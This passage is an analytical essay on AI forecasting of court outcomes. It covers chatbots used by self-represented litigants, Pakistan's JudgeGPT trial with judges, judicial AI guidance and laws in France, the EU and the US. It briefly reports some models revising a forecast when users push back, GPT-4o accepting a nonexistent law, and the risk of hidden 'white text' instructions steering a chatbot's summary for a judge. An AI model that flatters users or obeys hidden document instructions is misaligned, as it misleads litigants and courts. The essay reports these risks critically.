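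The benefits seen in Mexico may not carry over to chatbots, because there both sides saw the same forecast. If each side asks its own chatbot and supplies its own version of events, the forecasts could move further apart. Suppose the worker's chatbot gives her a 70% chance, the employer's gives her 25%, and trial would cost each side $10,000. She won't accept less than $25,000. The employer expects trial to cost

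0.25 × $50,000 + $10,000 = $22,500

and won't offer more than that, so they go to court. If both had seen a forecast of 50%, any amount between $15,000 and $35,000 would have left both of them better off than a trial. The technology that helped people settle in Mexico City could make settlement harder if each side consults it alone.

### Why people without lawyers are more exposed

A lawyer who advises a client spends much of the first meeting looking for facts that hurt the case. A worker who describes her dismissal to a chatbot will usually leave those facts out, sometimes because she doesn't know they matter. For example, one of Schneiders and colleagues' questions came from someone whose father had received a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o accepted the name and explained what the supposed law prohibits. The lawyer who answered the same question assumed the ticket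 was issued under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and also noticed that the question did not make clear whether the father was driving a car. Newer models may well do better, but they still depend on what the user tells them.

Users also tend to ask questions that suggest the answer they want. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her lawyer is gaslighting her already partly believes it. If she argues against a discouraging forecast, some models will change it. She may then feel that she has tested the forecast, when she has only added her opinion to the input.

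A correct forecast on the merits can still be useless, because courts reject many claims before considering who deserves to win. Shah and Levy explain, for instance, that federal courts hear disputes between people from different states only when more than $75,000 is at stake. If the worker's $50,000 claim rested on state law alone, a federal judge would have to dismiss it however strong it was, and she would lose the $405 filing fee. She could start again in a state court if the deadline had not passed by then. Similarly, once the judge had found Dela Torre's release valid, the strength of her original claim to benefits no longer mattered.

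Federal judges read self-represented people's papers generously and often overlook technical defects. This helps with a badly worded complaint, but judges still cannot hear a claim that is outside the court's powers.

Self-represented plaintiffs also lose much more often than most of them probably realise. They lost 96% of the time in federal district courts between 1998 and 2017, according to research cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. That figure presumably leaves out settlements, which make up about a fifth of the cases that end quickly. The loss rate also varies by claim, and some of those plaintiffs lost because they argued good claims badly. Still, a chatbot's forecast that a self-represented plaintiff in federal court has a 70% chance of winning is so far from the general record that it should rest on strong reasons.

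Many people get a second opinion on their claim when a lawyer declines to take it. American lawyers often take injury and employment claims for a share of the winnings, so a lawyer who turns one down is making a forecast and giving up a possible fee. The refusal may only mean that the claim is too small to be worth the lawyer's time. But someone turned down by three lawyers has a reason to doubt a chatbot that gives the claim a 70% chance of winning, since only the lawyers stood to lose money by being wrong.

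### Compared with no advice at all

Most people with modest claims don't have a competent lawyer as the alternative to a chatbot, though all of these comparisons assume they do. Alexander (2023), in *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, cites a 2017 survey in which 71% of low-income American households had faced a civil legal problem in the past year and received inadequate help or none with 86% of those problems. Alexander suggests that tools for predicting outcomes might narrow this gap by reducing uncertainty and making legal services cheaper, though data, methods and money still limited them when she wrote.

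The filing figures partly support this argument. Cases brought by lawyers did not decline as self-represented cases increased, which suggests that many of the new self-represented litigants would otherwise have stayed out of court rather than hired a lawyer. But some people may also have dropped their lawyers while others began to hire them. If most of the new self-represented litigants are newcomers to court, it is fair to compare a chatbot's forecast with the guess a person would make alone.

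People's own guesses about their cases are often poor. In Mexico City, for instance, the workers' side was nearly twice as optimistic as the statistical model. A chatbot estimate halfway between the two would still have been badly wrong, but it would have brought those workers much closer to the truth. So a chatbot can be worth consulting even if it doesn't match a good lawyer. It does have to improve people's estimates, which it won't do if it mostly repeats their own view back to them.

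An experiment could settle fairly directly whether consulting a chatbot helps people judge their chances in court. Researchers could ask people with real claims to estimate their chances, let a randomly chosen half consult a chatbot, ask everyone again, and compare both estimates with the results a year or two later. They would also have to follow the people who decided not to sue, since court records cannot show whether those claims were good.

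Better access for one person can burden others. Nippon Life puts its costs at $300,000, and a defendant without an insurer's resources might settle a worthless claim just to end the flow of motions. Judges also have to read the extra filings, and there are no more judges than before. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes Levy as saying that "it seems like access has gone up" because more people are walking into court. Whether access has improved depends on the results they get there.

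These costs strengthen the case for good forecasts, which could discourage people from filing bad lawsuits. They are a weaker reason to ban chatbots from discussing legal matters, as the order Nippon Life wants might do in Illinois. A ban would spare the insurer some motions, but it would also take help away from a tenant who has a sound defence and can't afford a lawyer.

A chatbot can help a person without a lawyer in some ways that don't require a forecast. It can calculate, for example, that a $20,000 offer is worth refusing only if her chance of winning is above 60%, and the arithmetic is reliable if the costs are right. It can also explain what a release does, list the documents the other side is likely to produce, and tell her to confirm the filing deadline with the court before doing anything else. She would still have to judge whether her chance is above 60%, but she would know which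 facts to ask about in a free half-hour at a legal advice clinic.

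## AI assistants for judges: Pakistan's trial and the limits courts set

The largest test of chatbot use by judges took place in Pakistan. Its trial courts had about 1.86 million pending cases in 2024, and the country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary and tested it with 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, in 118 district courts.

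JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the program searches about 128,000 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the question. The model then answers with footnotes that link to the source text. Its hidden instructions describe a legal assistant that helps with research, summaries, drafting and translation, with no mention of forecasting.

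The researchers assigned the judges at random to three groups. The largest group, 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and six 90-minute lectures on using it in court work and checking its answers. Another 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course but had no access to JudgeGPT. They could still use ordinary chatbots, and 55% of those who answered a later survey said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever tools judges were already using, not with work done without AI.

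Mehmood and colleagues report that the targeted lectures raised use fourfold. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had attended them had typed more than 200 prompts each on average, while those who had taken the general course had typed fewer than 50. The number of users who logged in during the month later fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 of 1,531 registered users in May 2026, perhaps because newer chatbots were better than the tool, which was built on GPT-4.

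### The 6.3% rise in resolved cases

Pakistan publishes court statistics by district, not by judge. The researchers therefore compared districts according to the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted lectures in the first wave, in March 2024. Districts with a larger share resolved more cases that year, compared with their own earlier record. The estimate is

extra cases per year ≈ 9,239 × share of judges trained

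In the median district the share was about 20%, which gives about 1,848 extra cases (0.20 × 9,239). That is 6.3% of the 29,200 cases an average district resolves in a year.

This comparison is weaker than the random assignment suggests. The researchers randomised judges, not districts, and a district's share also depends on how many of its judges volunteered. Districts with high and low shares did look similar before the trial, which is reassuring. But in 2024 the number of cases resolved nationwide rose by half, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million. The method removes the average rise, but if resolved cases rose faster in districts with many volunteers for some unrelated reason, the estimated effect of JudgeGPT would include the difference.

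The estimate also seems too large for how little the judges used the tool. An average district has about 20 judges, so if 20% are trained, 1,848 extra cases works out to roughly 450 a year for each of the four trained judges, or nearly nine a week. These judges typed about five prompts a week. Some of the gain could have come from other AI tools that the lectures taught them to use better, and a second wave of 492 judges joined in September 2024. Even so, it seems implausible that each prompt led to more than one extra resolved case. The paper's data summary also lists the maximum share of trained judges as 48, though a share cannot exceed 1. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts work faster, but the 6.3% estimate needs to be confirmed with records from later years.

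### Why appeals and writing scores say little about correctness

A court can resolve more cases by deciding them carelessly, so the researchers looked at appeals. At the median share, the estimated number of appeals fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of about 19. The drop is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections, so the safer reading is that appeals did not noticeably rise.

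Appeals are a poor measure of error because people may accept a wrong ruling if they can't afford to appeal, or appeal a correct one to gain time. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 rulings are wrong, and losers appeal 10% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. That gives 19 appeals. If JudgeGPT made a fifth of the judges 10% more likely to err, there would be two more wrong rulings per 1,000 but only about 0.2 more appeals. So small a rise in appeals would be easy to miss, but across the millions of cases Pakistan resolves each year, the additional wrong rulings would mean thousands of people wrongly losing.

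The outcomes of appeals would be more informative, since a higher court that overturns a ruling has at least examined it. Mehmood and colleagues expect to wait several years for enough of them.

The researchers also compared judgments that the same judge had written before and after the trial began. A GPT model chose the better of each pair based on clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later one about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the targeted lectures, and 42% of the time for judges without access, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Two Pakistani lawyers who read a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

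But neither the lawyers nor the model had the case file, so they could not check whether a clearly written judgment had the facts right. The judges themselves submitted the texts as part of the course, so they may have chosen their better work. And a language model may rate prose higher simply because another language model has polished it.

### What the judges asked

Judges most often asked general questions about the law, such as whether a plaintiff has to appear in person when filing a family suit. These questions made up about 40% of the average judge's conversations. Improving existing text accounted for 17%, writing new text for 15% and finding statutes or precedents for 12%. The targeted lectures moved judges towards editing and summarising, and away from open legal questions, where invented answers are harder to catch.

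These uses support the claim that an assistant can help judges with research and writing. The trial did not test outcome prediction, since no group received forecasts and the researchers did not measure how often JudgeGPT correctly predicted the winner.

In about 8% of the conversations with JudgeGPT on average, the judge described a particular case and asked what the ruling should be. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business that may have belonged to their father, and asked "what should be fate of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. If that share held for all 135,000 conversations recorded up to May 2026, judges asked for a ruling roughly 10,000 times.

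About 18% of the average judge's conversations fell into a broader category, in which the judge handed over the decision, the reasoning or the writing of the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. Mehmood and colleagues stress that judges did not use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That describes most conversations fairly, but nearly one in five is a lot for a task at the core of a judge's job.

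### When a draft proposes the result

Asking how a court should rule is different from asking how it will rule, but if the judge deciding the case adopts the answer to the first question, it also becomes the answer to the second.

Suppose the judge in the warehouse worker's case has heard the witnesses and decided that her dismissal was unfair. If the judge gives a chatbot that conclusion with the reasons and asks for a clear draft, the chatbot is helping with the writing. If the judge instead pastes in the hearing notes and asks for a judgment without saying who won, the chatbot has to pick a winner. The judge can still reject the draft, but it contains ten pages of orderly reasons for one side and none for the other, and the judge has thirty more cases waiting.

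A summary can also influence the result, even if no one has asked the chatbot to decide anything. If the chatbot reduces 400 pages of evidence to two and leaves out the unread occupational health report, the judge may never consider the point on which the claimant's case depends. Drafting a ruling could carry another risk. In the laboratory tests where models acted as judges, the stronger advocate's arguments often swayed their verdicts, and a chatbot's draft could bring that influence into a real ruling.

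How much this matters depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Pakistan's Supreme Court warned of it in *Ishfaq Ahmed v Mushtaq Ahmed*, a routine civil appeal that Courting the Law's *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan* dates to April 2025. According to Nukta, the court advised judges to trust AI-generated material but verify it. It also held that no tool should replace the human judge, and asked for national guidelines on what courts may use AI for, as CW Pakistan reports. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah, who wrote the judgment, had advised on the development of JudgeGPT.

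The warnings about automation bias in judges are much stronger than the evidence on how much it affects them. The racial difference in how American judges followed risk scores looks like selective trust, which can be as harmful as blind trust but needs a different remedy. The JudgeGPT trial adds little to this evidence. A detector classified about 15% of the text in judgments by judges without access to JudgeGPT as AI-written, and the share was about nine percentage points higher for judges who had both JudgeGPT and the targeted lectures. This suggests that judges used JudgeGPT's wording. But the researchers classified the conversations from the judges' prompts alone, without the replies, and did not check whether rulings followed what JudgeGPT had proposed.

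A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give many judges the same file, with a draft in favour of the worker for some, a draft in favour of the employer for others and no draft for the rest, and then compare the rulings. If the drafts made no difference, the fear would be exaggerated.

A more accurate assistant would not necessarily reduce the number of errors that get past the judge. If 10 of every 100 drafts are wrong and an alert judge catches eight of them, two errors get through. If a better model produces only two wrong drafts in 100, the judge sees so few mistakes that she may stop checking, and two errors still get through. Litigants would then face as many errors as before, without a judge checking the drafts.

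### American federal judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 answered. About 62% of those who answered had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily.

| Tool | Judges who had used it for work | Judges who used it weekly or daily |
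|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research tools | 38% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 4% |
| CoCounsel | 21% | 8% |
| Copilot | 15% | 3% |
| Gemini | 15% | 3% |
| Lexis+ AI or Protégé | 8% | 2% |
| Claude | 1% | 0% |

Judges used products made for lawyers more often than general chatbots. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at about 16%. Only two judges said they used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. Five said they used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". The questionnaire had no question about what these phrases meant in practice and no option for predicting an outcome, so a judge who had asked AI for a forecast might have ticked either or neither.

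With 112 answers, the 62% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Non-response is a bigger problem, because judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to reply, and heavy users less willing to admit their use. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, first naming AI tools they used for work and then saying they did not use AI in their work. Judges may also know little about AI use in their own offices, and several said they were unsure whether their staff used it.

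The judges had no common rule. A third allowed their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it and 24% had no official policy. Several ruled out using AI for reasoning and writing. One allowed research with AI but added, "we make the decision. We write the opinions." Another described a law clerk who asked a chatbot for a legal memo out of curiosity and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

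Practice has probably changed since then. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes federal judges trying AI for jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings. One magistrate judge used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up, which leaves little time to check the answer.

### Guidance for judges in England and Wales

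In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's current *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers all judges, including those in tribunals, and their staff. Its firmest rules are that judges must not enter private or confidential information into a public chatbot, must check anything an AI tool provides before relying on it, and must always read the underlying documents themselves. Judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name.

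The rest of the guidance is advice. It lists summarising long texts, preparing presentations and handling emails as potentially useful tasks. It does not recommend AI for legal research that the judge cannot verify independently, or for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". It also warns of "white text", instructions that a party hides in a document for a computer to read but not a person. A judge who had a chatbot summarise such a document might get the summary that the party wanted.

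By this standard, English judges should mostly avoid the most popular use of JudgeGPT. The comparison is a little unfair, because the guidance is mainly about public chatbots that don't draw on authoritative databases, while JudgeGPT searches real rulings and links to them. The objection to using AI for legal analysis is also based on the technology of 2025. It will weaken as models improve, unless the judiciary gives a reason that doesn't depend on how well they perform.

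The guidance does not mention predicting outcomes. A judge who asked a chatbot how a case was likely to end would be using it for legal analysis, which the guidance advises against but does not forbid. Judges have no general duty to disclose the research or preparation behind a judgment, so the warehouse worker would probably never find out if the judge in her case had looked at a forecast before ruling.

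### UNESCO and the Council of Europe

Many courts have no guidance on using AI. In 2023, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, surveyed people who work in justice systems. The consultation draft of its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024) reports that 44% already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

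The final version, UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025), appeared in December 2025. It contains fifteen principles, such as transparency, accountability and human oversight, according to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025). The guidelines advise courts and individual judges, but even their strictest passages have no legal force.

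A commentary published by Practice Source interprets UNESCO as rejecting any AI that replaces a judge's reasoning or influences it unnoticed. Its examples include systems that propose criminal sentences or apply the law to the facts in a way that shapes the judgment, even if a human signs it. On that interpretation, UNESCO is much stricter than the English judiciary. A chatbot's draft that picks the winner would be unacceptable, and so would a predicted sentence shown to a judge before she has decided, whether the software calls it a forecast or a recommendation. A forecast that a litigant obtains for her own use would not raise this objection, because it does not influence the judge.

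The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, addressed prediction directly in December 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. The charter is not binding either. Its five principles cover fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. Under the last, a judge should be able to review the data behind a software's result and remain free to depart from it. People should also be told if AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, and have the right to object so that a court hears them directly. This would give the warehouse worker considerably more protection than the English guidance does.

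An appendix to the charter sorts uses of AI into four groups, from those it encourages to those it treats with "the most extreme reservations". Better search tools for case law are in the first group. Predicting court decisions is in the third, along with profiling individual judges, to be considered only after further scientific study. Research since then has answered part of the scientific question, mainly by showing how much of the accuracy reported in early studies came from text written after the decision.

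The uses that call for the most extreme reservations include profiling individuals in criminal cases. They also include showing judges the mass of their colleagues' past decisions in order to tie them to the usual result, a practice close to the similar-case software in Chinese courts. The objection to this practice would apply even if the software described past rulings with perfect accuracy, because what other judges usually decide is not in itself a legal reason to decide the next case the same way.

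## Laws that restrict prediction: France, the European Union and the United States

The Council of Europe's 2018 charter listed the profiling of individual judges among the uses of AI that needed further study. Three months later, France made such profiling a criminal offence.

### The French ban on profiling judges

When France passed its justice reform law of 23 March 2019, it was preparing to put court decisions online in bulk, free of charge. Article 33 generally leaves judges' names in those decisions, but it bans anyone from reusing the identity data of *magistrats* (judges and prosecutors) or court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

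The law covers effects as well as purposes, so a developer who never meant to rank judges could still break it. It also covers "actual" practices, so accuracy is no defence, and it has no exception for academic research. A French version of Stiglitz's Supreme Court model, with a forecast for each named judge, would almost certainly be illegal. Forecasting without naming judges remains legal, and comparing one court with another is legal in principle.

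The ban predates ChatGPT, and it is unclear how it applies to a chatbot trained on thousands of published rulings. If a user asks how often a particular judge sides with employers, the answer is the kind of analysis the law forbids, but either the user or the developer could count as the one reusing the data.

The ban came from *Amendement no 1425*, by Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018), who were members of the governing party. They wanted to prevent people from ranking judges, for example by how harsh they were or whether they ruled more often for women than for men. Hiding judges' names would also have prevented this, but Forteza and Belhamiti (2018) had pointed out in *Amendement no CL721* that no European country did so and that court proceedings are public.

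Opposition members of parliament challenged the ban before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect. They argued that knowing more about how judges rule would make litigants more equal. The Council upheld the ban. It accepted that profiling could lead people to pressure judges and choose courts strategically, in ways that would harm the justice system, and it found no unjustified difference in treatment between litigants. In its two short paragraphs on this point, the Council did not discuss what litigants lose without this information.

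No prosecution under the ban seems to be widely known. The threat of prison may be enough to deter companies. Still, members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, remained worried and used a later amendment to ask for a report on the risk that legal technology firms would predict rulings and rate judges.

### How much a judge's identity improves a forecast

The ban would do litigants almost no harm if judges hardly differed. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, measured how much they differ using 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law gives judges few binding criteria for these decisions, so their personal habits probably matter more here than in most areas of law.

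A language model extracted about 30 facts from each judgment, such as what each parent had asked for, the child's preference and any history of abuse. Zambrano then trained 13 specialist programs, each on the rulings of one presiding judge, and a general program on 11,975 rulings by other judges. Each program predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. To comply with the ban, Zambrano replaced the judges' names with ordinary French words before linking them to outcomes.

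In the study's main comparison, the best specialist program had a macro-F1 of 92.85 out of 100 and the general program had 82.63, but they were tested on different cases. The specialist predicted 63 rulings by a single judge, and the general program predicted 2,376 rulings by many other judges. When both kinds of program predicted the single judge's cases in another run, the general program scored slightly higher, at 88.59 to 86.54.

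Zambrano also tested the general program on each of the 13 judges' cases, which allows a fairer comparison. The table averages those results for three standard types of machine-learning program.

| Type of program | Specialists, average macro-F1 | General program on the same cases | Judges for whom the specialist did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6 | 79.2 | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 81.7 | 78.8 | 9 of 13 |
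| Support vector classifier | 83.3 | 77.5 | 9 of 13 |

Training on the right judge therefore improved the score by about three to six points, much less than the ten in the headline. Leaving out the parents' requests and the child's preferences mattered far more, lowering the general program's score by about 18 points.

Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from the judge. Most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, so a specialist program could have learned about local families or the habits of the local court. The study also counted each child as a separate ruling and does not mention keeping siblings together. If siblings were split between the training and test data, the specialist had an advantage that the general program lacked. The facts also came from the judgments, so they may reflect what each judge chose to write down.

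The blogger pommedeterresautee helped develop SupraLegem, an earlier French tool for analysing rulings, and writes in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that adding judges' names did not improve the model and only changed the ethics. This result and the earlier finding of a gain could both be right, because judges may differ more in some areas of law than in others.

### Hidden differences and pressure on judges

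The main objection to the ban is that it hides differences between judges that the public has a right to know about. Zambrano describes a study of asylum decisions that compared three judges who usually granted asylum with three who rarely or never did. LGBTQIA+ claimants did far better before the generous judges, and the stricter judges heard a disproportionate share of vulnerable claimants. The researchers chose judges at the extremes, so most differences between judges will be smaller. But someone facing deportation could reasonably want to know about such a gap, and nobody can correct it without measuring it.

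The ban may also favour people who already know the judges. A lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for twenty years can tell a client what to expect from experience. A parent who goes to court once has no such experience, and the ban makes it illegal to sell her an analysis of the judge's past decisions instead.

Supporters of the ban can reply that a ranking may create differences that don't exist. Suppose two judges would decide every case identically, granting 70% of strong claims and 20% of weak ones. One hears 60 strong claims and 40 weak ones:

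0.70 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 50

The other hears 20 strong claims and 80 weak ones:

0.70 × 20 + 0.20 × 80 = 30

A ranking would show one judge granting 50% of claims and the other 30%, and newspapers might call the second judge harsh. She could then start granting weak claims to improve her figures. The similar-case software in Chinese courts may put similar pressure on judges.

A separate problem is that a company able to sue in several places would pick the court with the most favourable judges, while an employee usually has to go to the local court. This is a risk only where a party can choose the court and predict which judge will hear the case there. The ban also applies to the many disputes where a party can do neither.

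The reply justifies limits on publishing crude rankings better than it justifies a ban on all analysis. A narrower law could let researchers study named judges under supervision and publish the results without names. Zambrano's study comes close to this, but it gives each judge's city, the years covered and the number of cases, so local lawyers could probably identify some of them. It is uncertain whether publishing those details would comply with a law that covers effects as well as purposes, and a researcher who guesses wrong faces prison.

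### The EU's AI Act in the courtroom

The French ban restricts what a forecast may be about, whereas the European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates tools mostly according to who they are for. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 8(a) covers AI meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

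High-risk systems are legal but carry extra duties. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that AI may support judges but final decisions must remain a "human-driven activity". According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not change their classification, so a tool remains high-risk even if a judge makes the final decision.

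Article 6(3) exempts some tools that would otherwise be on the list, if they don't materially influence decisions. These include tools for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work and improving something a person has already finished. The table shows how the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies some tools for courts.

| What the tool does | Classification |
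|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the case file | High-risk |
| Suggests a result and wording based on similar past cases | High-risk |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for factual questions it missed | Exempt |
| Searches past cases by keyword or area of law | Exempt or outside the list |
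| Builds a timeline from the evidence | Outside the list |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside the list |

JudgeGPT, the assistant tested in Pakistan, would probably count as high-risk in the EU. It finds rulings by keyword, but then uses them to answer judges' legal questions and can draft text.

The timeline tool is the most debatable entry. The Commission reasons that such a tool organises evidence without evaluating it, but a timeline, like a summary, can leave out the document on which a case depends. The Commission accepts that a tool which summarises or selects the key arguments from a hearing transcript might be high-risk, and the same concern seems to apply to timelines.

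The high-risk classification creates duties for both the system's maker and the court that uses it. The maker has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it and resist automation bias. The maker also has to ensure that the system is appropriately accurate and state its level of accuracy in the instructions. The court has to assign competent people to oversee the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights and tell the people concerned that it is helping to decide their case. Those people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

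None of these duties applies to courts' tools yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that some systems on the market by then will get a grace period. The Commission's interpretation could also change. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The final guidelines are expected by the end of 2026, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

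### A judge, an arbitrator and a claimant with the same tool

The Act does not apply in England, so suppose the warehouse worker had lost her job in Dublin instead. A program processes the documents in her case, estimates her chance of winning at 70%, and generates reasons for the estimate.

If the program's maker sells it to courts and the judge in her case uses it, it is probably high-risk. None of the Commission's examples is a pure forecast, but one of them, a tool that suggests a result from similar past cases, is very close. A simpler program might not be covered. If it calculated the 70% only from the type of claim and the court's past results, its maker could argue that it neither interprets the facts nor applies the law. Such a program is realistic, since a model using only basic information did almost as well as the full one in the American civil study. It would be strange to regulate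 a draft judgment but not a number that could influence the judge just as much.

The law is less clear when a judge uses a general chatbot. The Act's rules depend on the purpose the developer intended, and a developer can say that its chatbot is not meant for deciding cases. Under Article 25, someone who gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties. A court could then become responsible for testing and documenting a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

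An arbitrator who used the program would probably be in the same position as the judge. Recital 61 covers dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, and an arbitrator's award binds them. It is less clear how the rule applies to a mediator, who only helps the parties reach an agreement. The forecast could still decide the dispute if she shows it to a worker who then accepts a low offer. The Commission mentions alternative dispute resolution in the heading of its examples but gives no example of it.

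Point 8(a) does not apply if the worker uses the program at home, because she is not a judicial authority or acting for one. For the same reason, it does not apply to her lawyer, her employer or her employer's insurer. The program still has to make clear that she is dealing with AI, but nobody has to test whether workers given a 70% chance win about 70% of the time.

It makes sense to treat judges more strictly because their decisions bind people who never chose the software, while a claimant can ignore a forecast or ask for another. But a wrong forecast can still do a claimant serious harm, for example by discouraging her from bringing a good claim. The strictest rules protect her when a trained judge reads the forecast, but hardly any rules protect her when she reads it alone. The strictest rules also don't cover a company that uses forecasts to decide which customers to sue.

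### Legal information and legal advice in the United States

In the United States, the rules on who may practise law can restrict forecasts. Each state prohibits people without a licence from practising law, though states define the practice of law differently. Non-lawyers can generally provide legal information, meaning general statements about the law or how courts work, but they usually need a licence to give legal advice, which applies the law to a particular person's situation.

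A forecast can be information or advice. "About 40% of dismissal claims in this court succeed" is information, and anyone may publish it. "You have a 70% chance of winning" is much closer to advice, because it is an assessment of one person's facts. Many forecasts fall between the two. A website could ask a worker for her type of claim, then her length of service, then whether her employer held a meeting, and show the success rate for matching cases after each answer. Each figure is a statistic about past cases, but after twenty questions it is in effect an opinion on her case.

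In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms, amounted to unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature quickly changed the law to allow such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A forecasting program with the same notice might well be legal in Texas, though the notice would do little to protect users who believe the forecast anyway.

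It is also unclear whether these rules apply to chatbots. In the Nippon Life suit, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a "person" and so cannot practise law. That argument is weaker as a defence of OpenAI itself, because a corporation is a legal person and chooses what to sell.

The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar chatbots from presenting themselves as lawyers or other licensed professionals and require them to tell users that they do not provide legal services. A forecast alone would remain legal, since a chatbot can tell someone they have a 70% chance of winning without claiming to be a lawyer.

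New York's Senate Bill 7263 goes further. As introduced, it would make a chatbot's owner liable for substantive answers that would be unauthorised practice if a person gave them, even if the owner tells users that they are talking to a machine. The bill could therefore cover a forecast about a user's own case, depending on how New York courts define legal advice. Congress and the New York legislature both begin new terms in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

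The New York approach would give people a way to recover money they lost because of a bad forecast. It could also lead developers to block all legal questions. Neither bill would require developers to measure how often their chatbots' forecasts come true. The New York bill could make even a well-tested forecast illegal because no lawyer gave it. The federal bill would allow untested forecasts as long as the chatbot did not claim to be a lawyer.

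## Researchers' own restrictions and the arguments that do not depend on accuracy

The law does not restrict most forecasting outside the courtroom, but researchers who build prediction systems have set their own limits. They usually put these limits in an ethics statement, a short passage on risks and intended uses near the end of a paper.

*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) released 85,000 rulings of Switzerland's highest court for other researchers to train models on. Niklaus and colleagues write that they want to help practitioners build tools for legal professionals, not to produce "a robot lawyer". Santosh and colleagues, who found that a model for Strasbourg cases used paragraph numbers, do not advocate any practical use of such systems. They think developers have a duty to test a system on different groups of cases and correct any disparities before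 deploying it, and they worry about how judges would respond to its scores.

More recent statements go further. Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues (2025), in *NyayaRAG*, gave the language model Llama 3.1 the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases together with statutes and earlier rulings. They describe the system as strictly for academic research and strongly discourage using it in live cases without human supervision. Yang and colleagues also restrict their Chinese criminal-law system to research, and list the steps required before anyone uses it in practice.

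| What the researchers ask | Niklaus and colleagues | Santosh and colleagues | Nigam and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research use only | No, they hope for practical tools | They do not advocate practical use | Yes | Yes |
| No use as legal advice | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight | Not mentioned | They raise it as a design problem | By qualified legal professionals | "Meaningful" oversight |
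| Testing before deployment | Fair deployment, in general terms | Across groups of cases | Further fairness audits | In each jurisdiction, with a bias assessment |
| No replacement of lawyers or judges | No "robot lawyer" | Not mentioned | Output must not determine legal outcomes | Yes |

Four papers are too few to establish a trend. But a stricter warning makes sense for Nigam and colleagues' system, because it also gives reasons for its predictions, which a layperson could easily mistake for advice.

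### Promises in the introduction

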